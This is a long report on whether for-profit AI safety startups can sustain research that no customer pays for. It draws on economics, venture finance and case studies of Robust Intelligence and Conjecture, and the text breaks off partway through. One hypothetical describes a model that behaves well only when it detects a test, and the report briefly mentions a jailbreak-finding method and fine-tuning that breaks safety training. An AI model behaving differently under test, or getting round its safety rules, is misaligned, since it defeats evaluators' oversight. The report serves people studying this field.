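# Whether for-profit AI safety startups can sustain research that no customer pays for

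## Why some safety research has no customer, and what venture investors buy

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or goals their makers never intended. Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) fund some of it, as do governments, universities and charitable foundations. A few founders have instead set up for-profit safety startups, young companies funded by private investment or sales whose stated purpose is to make AI systems safer.

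A for-profit AI safety startup has to sell something, but some of the research its founders care about most has no buyer. The company still has to pay the people who do that research, so it must fund the work from investment, donations or the profit on something that does sell. The founders bet that one company can do both, with the saleable work paying for the rest.

Conjecture (2022), a London startup, said when it announced itself that, of the options its founders had considered, a for-profit company with products on the market was the best way to scale up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Venture investors backed it. The software company AE Studio takes a similar approach, but funds its alignment team with profits from its consulting business, an arrangement economists call a cross-subsidy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives the same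 account in its employer profile, *AE Studio*, and says the team works on "neglected approaches". AE Studio has to earn the profit before it can spend it on research, whereas Conjecture could spend its investors' money first but owed them a valuable company later.

### Four ways to lack a customer

Suppose a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying. Once the method is public, every lab can use it, and even people who have never paid for an AI product are a little safer. But no single lab or person has a reason to cover the cost of the research alone.

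Two economists at the RAND Corporation, Richard Nelson in a 1959 paper and Kenneth Arrow in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), concluded that a market would not pay for enough basic research. Arrow reasoned that research produces information, which costs a lot to discover and almost nothing to copy. Society does best if everyone can have it free, but then its maker earns nothing. Information is also hard to sell, because the first buyer can pass it on and become a competitor, and because a buyer cannot judge what a finding is worth until he has seen it and no longer needs to pay. Patents help only in part, since using an idea tends to reveal it and staff change employers. In Arrow's view, basic research fares worst because its results feed mainly into other research. It is "especially unlikely to be rewarded" unless the firm stops others from using what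 it found, which slows everyone's progress.

Arrow also showed that even an inventor with perfect legal protection may not collect the full gain from a major invention. In his example, an invention cuts the cost of making a product from c to c′ in an industry where competition had held the price at c. The inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty of at most c − c′ per unit, because above that they would return to the old method. If the saving is modest, the inventor charges the full amount and collects the whole gain. If the saving is very large, the most profitable price for the product is below c, so part of the gain goes to consumers through lower prices. Arrow tentatively concluded that this creates a bias against major inventions. A safety method that averted a catastrophe would be an extreme case, since most of the people it saved would not have paid for it.

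*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the same economics to AI safety. Companies have worked hard to refine reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, and it remains central to their products. Exploratory work, such as the search for systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, probably gets too little effort. Trout bases this conclusion on theory and the character of the work, not on measured spending. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for compulsory insurance that would help pay for exploratory research.

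The theory predicts that companies will do too little research, not that they will do none. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American computing research, pointed out that companies fund some basic science to follow the frontier and understand what their rivals are doing. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, as summarised in AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, added that taking part may be the best way to stay connected to a research community, and that in some unusual markets, such as those where a government is the only buyer, basic research can show that a firm is competent. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his old argument but had dropped the idea that basic researchers work with little thought of practical use. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's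 team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. A company's paid work can therefore raise fundamental questions, which makes research that sells harder to separate from research that doesn't than a budget suggests.

Some research lacks a buyer because nobody can say whether or when it will work. The usual example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoner with goals would think and choose. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay by a staff member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes the commercial case for safety companies but excludes this field. It argues that market feedback harms theoretical work because a company with no clear business case has to move to something that has one. The essay says two theory-minded non-profits,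 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, probably should not be for-profit ventures. Arrow's account adds the problem of scale. Early in a line of research it is hard to rank the options, so the sensible course is to try many and discard the failures. A large corporation with dozens of small projects can absorb those failures, but a startup with twelve researchers and two ideas can't.

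A finding can also be unwelcome to the party that could use it most. For example, an outside tester might show, a week before launch, that a new model behaves well only when it detects a test. The lab that paid for the work would then have to delay the launch or knowingly release a model with this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and how companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. These incentives give labs a motive for not wanting to know about problems, but they don't show how often labs have acted on it.

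Trout's article describes a precedent from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. The American industry later set up a body to inspect plants, and owners must belong to it to get a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. So there can be demand for unwelcome findings, but in this case it took an accident and the threat of regulation to create it.

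The remaining possibility is that the customers do not exist yet. Software that watches AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and stops them when they misbehave has little value while companies run few agents, but may have a great deal once they run millions. Founders usually bet on this explanation because demand can grow with time. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Eric Ho guesses that businesses will spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, and advises startups to begin with short-term safety problems and work towards long-term ones. The Apollo essay makes a similar comparison with IT security, which is about 5–10% of the IT market, but acknowledges that the share for AI could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy. Both figures are analogies with other industries, made by people who favour for-profit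 safety companies.

There is some sign of a market in insurance. Trout lists several startups that sell insurance against AI failures, alongside the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re, but their policies cover only small and medium product accidents. The weak point in betting on a future market is that customers may well arrive and want something other than the neglected research the company was founded to do.

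### What a venture investor buys

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. The company doesn't have to repay the money or pay interest on it. Investors profit only if they can later sell their shares for much more than they paid.

Startups raise venture money in rounds. In each round the founders and investors agree on a valuation, a figure for what the company is worth before the new money arrives. For a company without sales, the valuation rests mostly on expectations. Say they settle on $40 million and the investors put in $10 million. The company is now worth $50 million on paper, and the investors own a fifth of it. If it spends $5 million a year, the new money will last two years.

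Well before those two years run out, the founders have to raise money again. To get a higher valuation, they need to show new sales, a new product, or a new research result that investors believe will lead to a product. Suppose new investors put in $30 million, and the company is valued at $120 million before their investment. They get a fifth of the company, the first investors' share shrinks from 20% to 16%, and the founders and staff go from 80% to 64%. There can be several such rounds before an exit, when another company buys the startup or it lists on a stock exchange. If the startup sold for $1 billion with no further rounds, the first investors would receive $160 million for their $10 million. If it sold for $30 million, the founders would probably get nothing, because venture investors usually hold shares that entitle them to their own money back first.

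Most of these investments disappoint, and Ho's essay warns that any venture-backed company has a relatively low chance of success. If one in ten of a fund's companies succeeds and the others return nothing, each success must return ten times the money invested in it for the fund to break even. A laboratory that earns a modest profit every year is a good business, but a venture fund would count it as a failure. The Apollo essay acknowledges that a lot of good safety research might pay on a small scale without ever attracting investors, and might fit better in a non-profit, a small consultancy or a money-losing division of a larger organisation.

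Investors therefore buy a claim on the company's future value, and they can fund research that has no customer today if they think it might raise that value. *There should be more alignment driven startups* proposes that they fund speculative experiments that existing organisations hesitate to pay for, in return for outsized rewards if the experiments prove useful. Venture funding answers Arrow's worry about uncertainty well, because a fund with small stakes in many risky companies can survive the failure of most of them. It doesn't solve the problem of copying. If a startup's best result is a method that every lab can take from a published paper, investors can lose their money even when the experiment succeeds, unless the company keeps the method secret or sells something built on it. Venture funds also commonly aim to return money to their own backers within about ten years, which limits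 how long they can wait for a return.

The National Research Council noted that commercial pressure tends to move research money towards improving existing products, and that large organisations with more to spend can better resist it. A startup between funding rounds is about as exposed to this pressure as a research organisation can be. The danger is drift, a lasting shift of staff and money away from the research gap the startup was founded to fill.

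### Who could pay

Frontier labs are the most natural customers, because they have the models and the expertise to use what a safety company finds. But there are few of them, and they can hire the same researchers themselves. The Apollo essay warns that labs will soon ask a company that sells them safety tests for capability tests and training environments, which are more profitable. It adds that the labs may be too small a market, in which case a startup ends up building products for ordinary businesses.

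Business customers will pay for safety that saves them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Safety training data lowers a firm's costs, but each extra batch saves less than the one before, so the firm stops investing when the next batch costs more than the accidents it would prevent. Competition pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety training benefits all the firms but its fees do not capture the whole benefit. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and business customers would probably ignore them too, because a firm counts only the losses that fall on itself.

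Governments can buy safety tools for the AI systems they use, and they can also fund research as a public good. Arrow concluded that a body not governed by profit and loss has to finance part of research. People who promote safety startups largely agree. Ralston, who founded a venture fund for such companies, says in *How profits can drive AI safety* that some challenges "demand public investment". BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* acknowledges that many non-profits do critical work that is hard to support commercially.

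Some founders have looked for a legal form that lets them take investors' money without promising to put profit first. One such form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. A PBC can sell products and raise venture capital like an ordinary company. Apollo Research became a PBC when it left its non-profit sponsor.

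The same four questions apply to each company below. What was its founding gap? Who has paid for its work? What research did it publish each year? What changed, and do investors, customers, new evidence or staff departures best explain the change? The explanation needs the most care, because a company that drops a line of research after it fails can look the same from outside as one that drops it because nobody would buy it.

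## The case for and against paying for this research with venture capital

Founders, grantmakers and researchers have argued about safety startups mostly in essays and comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Almost all of them accept that investors have far more money than donors, and that a company that has to grow will be under pressure to do what its customers want. They disagree about how much of the investors' money goes to research that nobody buys, and how long that funding lasts.

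### Investors' money and donors' money

Eric Ho made the financial case for venture capital in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, published in December 2023. He had co-founded a recruiting software company that raised about $80 million, and he later became chief executive of Goodfire, a venture-backed interpretability startup. He argued that donations limit how fast a non-profit can grow, while investors' money could support many more safety organisations at once and let them hire people who would never have joined a charity.

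Venture investors put far more money into AI than grantmakers put into AI safety. BlueDot Impact puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion for 2025, a thousandth of which would be $190 million. It gives the example of Flapping Airplanes, a startup that got $180 million from investors in a single round, about as much as some of the biggest funders of AI safety donate in a year.

But that total covers all investment in AI, most of which had nothing to do with safety. The portfolio of Ralston's Safe AI Fund is a better guide to what investors buy when safety is the aim. The fund has backed one company that proves where an AI model is physically running, another that develops insurance standards for AI agents, and a third that defends small businesses against digital attacks. It has also funded work on biological threats, identity checks and data centre security. All of these have plausible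 customers. Ralston thinks some other challenges need public investment, including existential threats from misaligned systems. A good deal of the research that no customer pays for is about those threats.

Ho also argued that spending on risk and compliance will rise with AI revenue, so safety companies could become large and pay for research themselves. Suppose businesses spend $100 billion a year on AI, 6% of it goes to risk and compliance (in line with Ho's guess), and safety companies collect all of that. If they put 2% of their $6 billion in revenue into unpaid research, it would get $120 million a year. The market determines AI spending and the share that goes to risk and compliance, but the companies choose how much of their revenue to put into research. Competition pushes that amount down, since a rival that does no such research can charge less or hire more salespeople.

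Ho suggested getting around this by finding a business that can't succeed without safety research. For instance, a company that automates recruiters' phone interviews would probably have to explain why its system rejected a candidate, so it would need interpretability. He thought the hard part was finding a market that depends so closely on safety research. If founders do find one, customers are paying for the research, and the company has no reason to extend it beyond what those customers need.

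The 2026 LessWrong post *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues that companies act on safety when harm becomes expensive, which is a reason to expect demand to grow. It cites xAI, which restricted its Grok chatbot's image generation after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised pictures of real people, and Character.AI, which announced new safety features after families had sued it over teenagers' deaths. The author expects AI safety to follow cybersecurity, where costly breaches created a large industry. The xAI and Character.AI cases are good evidence that liability creates demand for safeguards, but weak evidence about research that no customer pays for. A lawsuit needs a victim and a product that has already done harm, and much of this research concerns systems that don't exist yet.

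Supporters of startups also say that donors are unreliable. The same post cites the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in 2022 after granting roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months. BlueDot Impact argues that a company with a strong business case is safer from this kind of shock, because if one investor loses interest, many others remain. Research that no customer pays for has no business case of its own, so it gets this protection only if the rest of the company has one.

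Investors also tend to lose interest at the same time. Andrews (2013), in a Stanford article, reports that almost a third of the planned stock market listings that companies abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were abandoned in 2000, when the dot-com bubble collapsed. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, worry that a relatively small number of investors hold and steer a substantial fraction of the money that goes into radical new technology.

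Carol, in *Don't default to nonprofit*, expects a wave of donations from people who made money at Anthropic and OpenAI, and thinks AI safety funding could grow a hundredfold. She still favours companies, because nobody can hire a hundred times as many trusted grantmakers, and customers and investors can allocate money without them. In the comments, a grantmaker at Longview, which directs philanthropic money, argued instead that if donors are about to have that much, this may be the easiest time in history to start an ambitious non-profit. Austin, of the donation platform Manifund, replied that money alone won't fix slow decisions. His own projects had waited weeks or months while each funder asked why another wasn't paying.

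The two sides disagree about whether money or judgement is scarce. If money is scarce, the new donations considerably weaken the case for venture capital. But a good researcher could still go unfunded in a rich field if grantmakers lack time or fear funding something harmful. Carol suspects that this is the problem. The grantmaker conceded that money would not solve everything but saw reasons for optimism.

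Carol also compares a charity's tax advantage with a company's better chance of growth. A donor who pays tax at 37% can give a charity $1 for every 63 cents they could put into a company after tax, so the charity gets about 59% more. She thinks the company's better chance of growth can easily outweigh this, and gives the example of an extra 10% chance of becoming ten times as large. That chance raises the expected size from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, a gain of 90%. This is more than the charity's 59%, though by a smaller margin than her wording implies. It also assumes that an organisation ten times as large does ten times as much of the work its founders wanted. If it does only six times as much, the expected gain falls to 50%, which is less than the charity's.

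Carol generally advises against using a company for research that has no buyer, because a company earns money only from goods it can withhold from people who don't pay. She suggests asking who benefits from the work and whether any of them can pay, and falling back on donations if nobody can.

### What customers can tell a researcher

Some founders who could get donations prefer customers, because customers tell them quickly when they are wrong. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes a comment in which Dave Orr says that non-profits easily end up doing things that they hope matter and that sound good to funders, who make decisions once a year. Carol puts the gap between fundraising rounds at three to twelve months, while a company can see its sales change in days.

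BlueDot Impact goes further, arguing that researchers can keep a line of work going for years by persuading grantmakers and one another, without anybody using the results. It accepts that many safety startups will drift towards more profitable work, but thinks this is often a good thing because some missions were badly conceived.

That defence works for a product, but much less well for research that nobody would buy even if it were excellent. A company might have two such projects, one heading for a breakthrough and the other for a dead end. Neither brings in revenue, so if the founders take the lack of sales as a sign of failure, they will close both without learning which was better. BlueDot offers no way for a company to tell necessary work that has no customer from a bad idea.

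Customers can also judge a product correctly but tell its makers little about the danger that led them to found the company. Suppose a startup sells software that flags false statements by a customer service chatbot. Within weeks, its clients know whether the software catches invented refund policies. They can't tell whether the same method would catch a far more capable model that was hiding its aims, and have no reason to pay anyone to find out. The startup might sensibly pick a smaller problem that its clients can judge, but the good feedback it then got would be about that problem.

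Feedback from donors is also flawed. BlueDot mentions the pressure to publish at prestigious conferences, please grantmakers and build empires, and notes that a grant-funded project can fail without anyone noticing, whereas a bankruptcy is hard to miss. But a company's survival depends on its business. It can go bankrupt even if its research is sound, or prosper after abandoning that research.

### Speed and direction

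Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, thinks the main problem with companies is their direction. A company may move faster, but "going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter". In a passage quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, she argues that non-profits distort their founders' incentives slightly, because donors usually want roughly what the founders want, while companies distort them massively, because customers buy things to make their own lives better now.

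Woods's argument has a break-even point. Suppose donors would give a non-profit $5 million a year, all of it for the founding gap, and investors would give a company $50 million. The company does as much of the intended research as the non-profit if it spends 10% of its money on that gap. It does twice as much at 20% and half as much at 5%. So a company whose priorities are massively distorted can still do at least as much of this research as a non-profit if it raises far more money. The better choice depends on how far the share falls over the years, which the founders can't know when they choose.

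Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave two examples of how commercial pressure can pull a company away from safety work in a reply to Ho's essay. In the first, founders build a product only to subsidise safety research, but whenever both need the same people, the product gets them because the company may not survive without it. In the second, a company sets out to test the most advanced AI models because they are the most dangerous, but ends up testing ordinary ones because far more businesses will pay for that.

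Hobbhahn worried most that each step would seem reasonable. A founder can always say that a little more revenue now will help the research later, and sometimes that is true. But along the way, some investors come in only for the product and some staff join only to ship it, which makes the next step harder to refuse. He advised founders to choose a business model that needs the safety work, build a team that can resist commercial pressure, and take money only from funders who understand the mission. Ho agreed with most of this. His essay had already recommended that such companies become public benefit corporations, though he thought stronger and more unusual arrangements would put investors off after the 2023 boardroom crisis at OpenAI.

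Another commenter objected that Hobbhahn's points all amount to saying that people could do better alignment work if they didn't have to worry about profit. He said this is true only of people with another source of money, which many researchers lacked. This is the best reply to Woods and Hobbhahn, but its strength depends on how much grant money is available. It was stronger in 2023, when safety researchers complained of a severe shortage of grants, than it will be if the donations that Carol expects arrive. It also applies more to some researchers than others, since someone whom three funders have turned down loses little by trying investors.

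Sceptics often cite OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, roughly half of its safety researchers left in 2024, many complaining that safety had lost priority. OpenAI drifted seriously from its mission, but it builds frontier models, which takes vastly more capital than studying or testing them. Supporters of venture funding also cite Anthropic for the safety research it funds, while sceptics cite it for joining the AI race.

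Investors can change a company's direction before it has any customers. A founder who needs a new round in eighteen months will tend to choose work that makes a good demonstration. Some investors might be patient enough to value a slow, technical bet, and several supporters of safety startups hope to build a community of such investors. For now, as Ralston writes, investors who back safety startups are seeking returns.

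### A worked budget

The pressure to earn revenue is easier to judge with numbers. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to be round and roughly plausible for a successful AI startup.

Suppose a venture fund buys shares in a safety company at a valuation of $1.25 billion and wants ten times its money back. If the company never issues another share, it must become worth $12.5 billion. If buyers will then pay 15 times its yearly revenue, a price for a company they expect to keep growing, it needs revenue of $12.5 billion ÷ 15, or about $830 million a year.

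The company will probably raise more money first. If it sells a fifth of itself to new investors, the fund's stake shrinks by a fifth, and the company has to be worth about $15.6 billion ($12.5 billion ÷ 0.8) for the fund to get the same return. The revenue target rises to just over $1 billion.

If the company employs twenty researchers whose work no customer buys, and each costs $1 million a year including the computers they use, the total is $20 million a year. The burden this places on the company depends on its size.

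| Yearly revenue | Share taken by a $20 million research team |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 100% |
| $50 million | 40% |
| $200 million | 10% |
| $830 million | 2.4% |

If the company reaches the revenue the fund hopes for, the research team will be a minor expense, and a board might keep it for recruitment and reputation alone. The team is harder to justify earlier, when revenue is $200 million and still has to quadruple. Managers will ask what else they could do with the $20 million it costs. Suppose spending that money on sales and product would add $10 million in yearly revenue. If the company is valued at 15 times revenue, that would add $150 million to its value. An investor who cares only about returns should prefer the research only if it would add at least as much.

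Research that no customer pays for might still help the company. A well-known research team can attract engineers who would otherwise go to a frontier lab, and one of its findings might become a product. But these are reasons to keep only the research that helps recruitment or leads to products, so they favour some subjects over others. Founders who control the board can also simply decide to spend the money. With $200 million in revenue, they can afford to, as long as they don't need new investors who object.

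The arithmetic is quite different for a company that fails. If a startup raises $50 million, spends a third of it over four years on research that no customer pays for, never finds a market and closes, its investors lose nearly everything. The research has still received about $17 million, more than half of what the FTX Future Fund granted to all its AI safety projects. If ten startups did the same, investors would have spent $167 million on research that nobody bought and recovered none of it. This is attractive to a donor because investors have paid for the research.

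A failed startup's research can still benefit the field, but the company has to publish it, or at least let its staff take what they learnt to their next jobs. A startup that keeps its methods secret in the hope of a sale may leave behind only code that nobody maintains. BlueDot Impact argues that without these companies the research wouldn't exist at all, and that companies sometimes give things away, as Volvo did with its patent on the three-point seat belt. It adds the condition that startups bring new people into the field. If researchers spend four years at a startup that fails, and would otherwise have worked at a non-profit and published everything, the field loses the work they would have published.

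Investors could not knowingly go on funding research that no customer pays for. If a few years go by without a large success, the next founders will find it harder to raise money. A researcher can reasonably count on a venture-funded company for as long as its cash lasts, which is often two or three years. A programme that needs ten years has to survive several rounds of fundraising, or the pressures that come with the company's success.

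### Evidence from other industries

AI safety startups are too few and too young to study statistically. Economists have studied how research at other technology companies changes when their owners change, and the best evidence is about what happens when investors get their money back.

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) studied whether listing on a stock market changes what a company invents. Companies often list just after a breakthrough and would probably have become less inventive anyway, so comparing them before and after listing would be misleading. Bernstein instead compared companies that completed a listing with companies that applied for one and then withdrew. The second group might have withdrawn because something was wrong with them, so he also used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each company filed. Companies were much more likely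 to withdraw if the index fell in that period. Such a fall has little to do with the quality of any one company's research, so it sorted similar companies into listed and private ones almost by chance.

Bernstein's sample, according to Andrews, had nearly 2,000 companies and almost 40,000 patents from 1985 to 2003. In the five years after filing to go public, the companies that went through with it produced as many patents as before, but other inventors cited those patents about 40% less, which Bernstein took as a sign that the work had become more conventional. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that had gone public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell 48%. The companies that remained private carried on much as before. As a check, Bernstein looked at two-month market movements outside the period when a company was deciding whether to go public, and found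 they had no effect on later innovation.

Newly listed companies made up for some of this by buying technology. Within five years, patents from acquisitions accounted for almost a third of their portfolios and were better than the ones they produced themselves. *Going Public* (2015), a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, also suggests that companies take less risk after listing, since they bring out more innovations but fewer breakthroughs.

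Bernstein's result suggests that going public could harm a safety startup's research. It doesn't count against private investors, and may even count in their favour, since the companies that stayed private held steady. However, Bernstein measured patents, which cover inventions a company hopes to own, and research that no customer pays for, such as a paper on why neural networks deceive people, may never lead to a patent. If listed companies grow cautious even about inventions they can own, they are probably no bolder with findings they give away, but Bernstein didn't test that.

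In *IPOs and Innovation*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Bernstein (2012) wrote that the results do not necessarily show that stock market listings are bad for innovation. The prospect of a listing may persuade investors to fund inventive companies, and inventors who leave often start new companies. Similarly, a safety researcher who quits after a listing might use the money from her shares to fund the next ten years of her own work.

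Innovation fell less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, and could therefore resist shareholders more easily, than at companies that split the two jobs. This suggests that founders might protect research by keeping control, at least in listed companies.

Many startups are sold to a larger company and never go public. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied the kind of company that buys them in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*. They matched more than 4,000 listed American companies with 452,297 scientific articles their employees published between 1980 and 2006. Over that period, the average number of articles per publishing company fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents doubled.

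Part of the fall in publishing came from new companies that published little. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut back too, from about 19 articles a year to about 14 a decade later, and the decline was concentrated in the most influential journals. IBM's scientists published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its yearly patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

The companies might have stopped because science had become more expensive, or because it had become less valuable to them. Arora and colleagues tested these explanations by looking at how the stock market valued companies' existing research. If new research had become more expensive, companies that already had a lot of it should have become more valuable, because it would be hard to replace. If research had become less useful to its owners, their existing research should have lost value. The evidence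 supported the second explanation. At companies with established research programmes, the stock market value associated with one additional article fell from about $900,000 in the 1980s to about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s, while patents kept their value.

Patents cited scientific articles at least as often as before, and the articles they cited were no older. Science remained useful to inventors in general but became less profitable for the company that paid for it. Safety research that no customer pays for is in a similar position today. Other explanations for these findings remain possible, including a change in what companies chose to publish. Possible causes of the fall in profitability include fiercer competition and the growing ease of buying inventions from universities and startups.

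Arora and colleagues found the same change in acquisition prices. Among nearly 27,000 acquisitions, buyers in the early years paid more for companies with a strong record of scientific publication. In the later years they paid nothing extra for it, though they still paid for patents. Arora and colleagues also tracked the acquired companies' scientists for three years before and after each sale. They found no drop in the scientists' publications after acquisitions made between 1985 and 1996, but a drop of about a third of the average after those made between 1997 and 2004.

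This evidence applies fairly well to a safety startup that sells itself to a large technology company, and less well to one that stays independent. The data end in 2006, before the large AI laboratories existed. Industries also differed, with drug companies publishing more over the period, though less in the top journals. The stock market can't explain the whole decline, because in a smaller European sample, publications fell at about the same rate in private companies as in listed ones.

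Neither study covers the years when a startup is funded by venture capital. Lerner and Nanda do, in a review of what venture capital has funded. They think it has been important for innovation, but one of their main concerns is that only a very narrow band of technologies meets venture investors' requirements. Of all this evidence, theirs applies most directly to safety startups, because a safety startup has to pass the same selection before it can do any research. Interpretability tools might meet investors' requirements, but a ten-year programme in agent foundations almost certainly would not.

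Lerner and Nanda also regret that venture firms have become less strict in overseeing the companies they own. Most investors would agree, but a founder with an unprofitable research team might welcome the looser oversight. A board that asks few questions about the research budget will leave it alone for longer, but it will also fail to notice if the founder quietly drops the research.

### Robust Intelligence after its sale to Cisco

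Robust Intelligence, an American company that the mathematician Yaron Singer founded with Kojin Oshiba, is a recent example of an exit close to AI safety. It sold software that tests AI models for weaknesses and blocks harmful inputs and outputs. Cisco Investments' *Robust Intelligence* lists Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global among its backers, and JPMorgan Chase and the US Department of Defense among its customers. Because it had products to sell, it never depended on unpaid research as heavily as a pure alignment company would. But it also published research that anyone could use, some of it plainly about the safety of AI models.

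Cisco, the networking company, still advertises this earlier work. Robust Intelligence's researchers had a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which uses AI to find prompts that make a model such as GPT-4 ignore its safety rules, often within minutes. They studied how to extract a chatbot's training data. They also found that fine-tuning, the extra training businesses use to adapt a model to their needs, can break the model's safety training. This last finding was useful both to a company selling protection for such models and to anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights.

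Cisco was already an investor in Robust Intelligence and a customer when it announced in 2024 that it would buy the company. Neither side published the price, according to CTech's *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer's Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security*, so outsiders can't tell what return the venture investors made. The deal closed that October. Cisco put the technology into AI Defense, a product that protects businesses' AI systems, and made the researchers the core of a new team called Foundation AI.

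The team kept publishing. In April 2025 Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues released a language model for cybersecurity that anyone can download, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025). They made it by training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 further on security texts. On some security tasks it matched a version of Llama with almost nine times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Singer and Oshiba both co-wrote the report, so the founders were still doing research six months after the sale.

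A version that reasons through problems before answering followed in January 2026. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's score on a multiple-choice test about cyber threats as 69.1%, compared with 69.2% for the much larger Llama 3.3.

The earlier papers were about how AI models fail and how attackers can exploit them, but most of what Cisco now describes as Foundation AI's work uses AI to help security analysts, for example by sorting alerts, hunting for intruders or deciding which software flaws to fix first. The team still studies one kind of risk from AI itself, that a business will install a model somebody has tampered with. The simplest explanation for the shift is that it suits Cisco, which sells security products to large organisations. The researchers may also have wanted it, since language models were becoming much more useful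 for security work in those years.

Cisco's AI Defense product continued to test AI models. Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*, reports that since November it has used one of Anthropic's most capable models to attack customers' AI systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. This work therefore has more computing power and probably more customers than it had when Robust Intelligence was a startup. It serves businesses that want to know whether their own systems are secure.

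*Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), Foundation AI's latest release, published on 2 December 2026, presents an open benchmark that measures how well AI agents analyse security problems, break into systems, defend them and repair their flaws. Other researchers can use it for free, including those who worry about the misuse of such agents, and Cisco also has an obvious commercial reason to want the results.

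## Conjecture: an alignment company that planned to live on products

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture in April 2022 after almost a year of preparation. Unlike Robust Intelligence, which had products to fund its work, Conjecture started with researchers and investors, and its founders expected to find products later. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was coming to an end.

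Leahy and Black had helped found EleutherAI, an online collective that set out in 2020 to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and later released several large language models that anyone could download. Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that worked on the software behind the Tezos cryptocurrency. Most of Conjecture's early staff came from EleutherAI or had been independent researchers.

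### Why the founders chose investors over donors

In its founding post, Conjecture argued that a company could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free. If enough investors were interested, the founders could pick those who supported the mission and then promise researchers several years to develop an idea. The founders also kept complete control of the company.

The backers they named included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The list includes only individuals, who can invest for reasons other than profit more easily than venture funds can.

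Leahy defended the choice the next day in a question session, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). Ethan Perez, another researcher, asked why the company needed products when donors such as FTX seemed to have plenty of money. He said products take a lot of work and can speed up the race between AI companies. Leahy replied that FTX's charitable fund hadn't existed when the founders started the company, and that other donors set more hurdles and conditions than Silicon Valley investors did. The founders wanted at least $10 million, and donors rarely gave that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas. He added that Conjecture would change its strategy if donors offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

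Conjecture planned to spend the first few months on infrastructure and models, then try several kinds of subscription software and develop whichever proved popular. Separate teams would build the products, so they wouldn't take engineers away from research. Leahy expected this to be easy, because "economic opportunities are falling from the sky like candy". Within five years he wanted to be able to turn a billion dollars into many small teams working on different approaches to alignment, and he thought talent would be the scarcest resource.

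According to Leahy, the investors cared more about progress than profit and would have thought it unwise to settle on a main product so early. This gave the founders a lot of freedom in the first year, but it also meant they hired researchers before finding out whether anybody wanted to buy what the company might make.

One questioner asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity's interests if it became very powerful. Leahy said no reliable mechanism existed and most attempts at one were "security theater". He offered his own record and a pledge to stay in control, so the research depended on the founders continuing to believe in it.

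### The first research programme

Conjecture began with three lines of research. The first was a new way of thinking about language models, as simulators that run characters. A model that predicts text can continue a physicist's lecture or a swindler's letter equally well, so it may be misleading to ask what the model itself wants. In this view, any goals would belong to the characters, here the physicist and the swindler. Two people who publish together as "janus" wrote the main essay on this idea.

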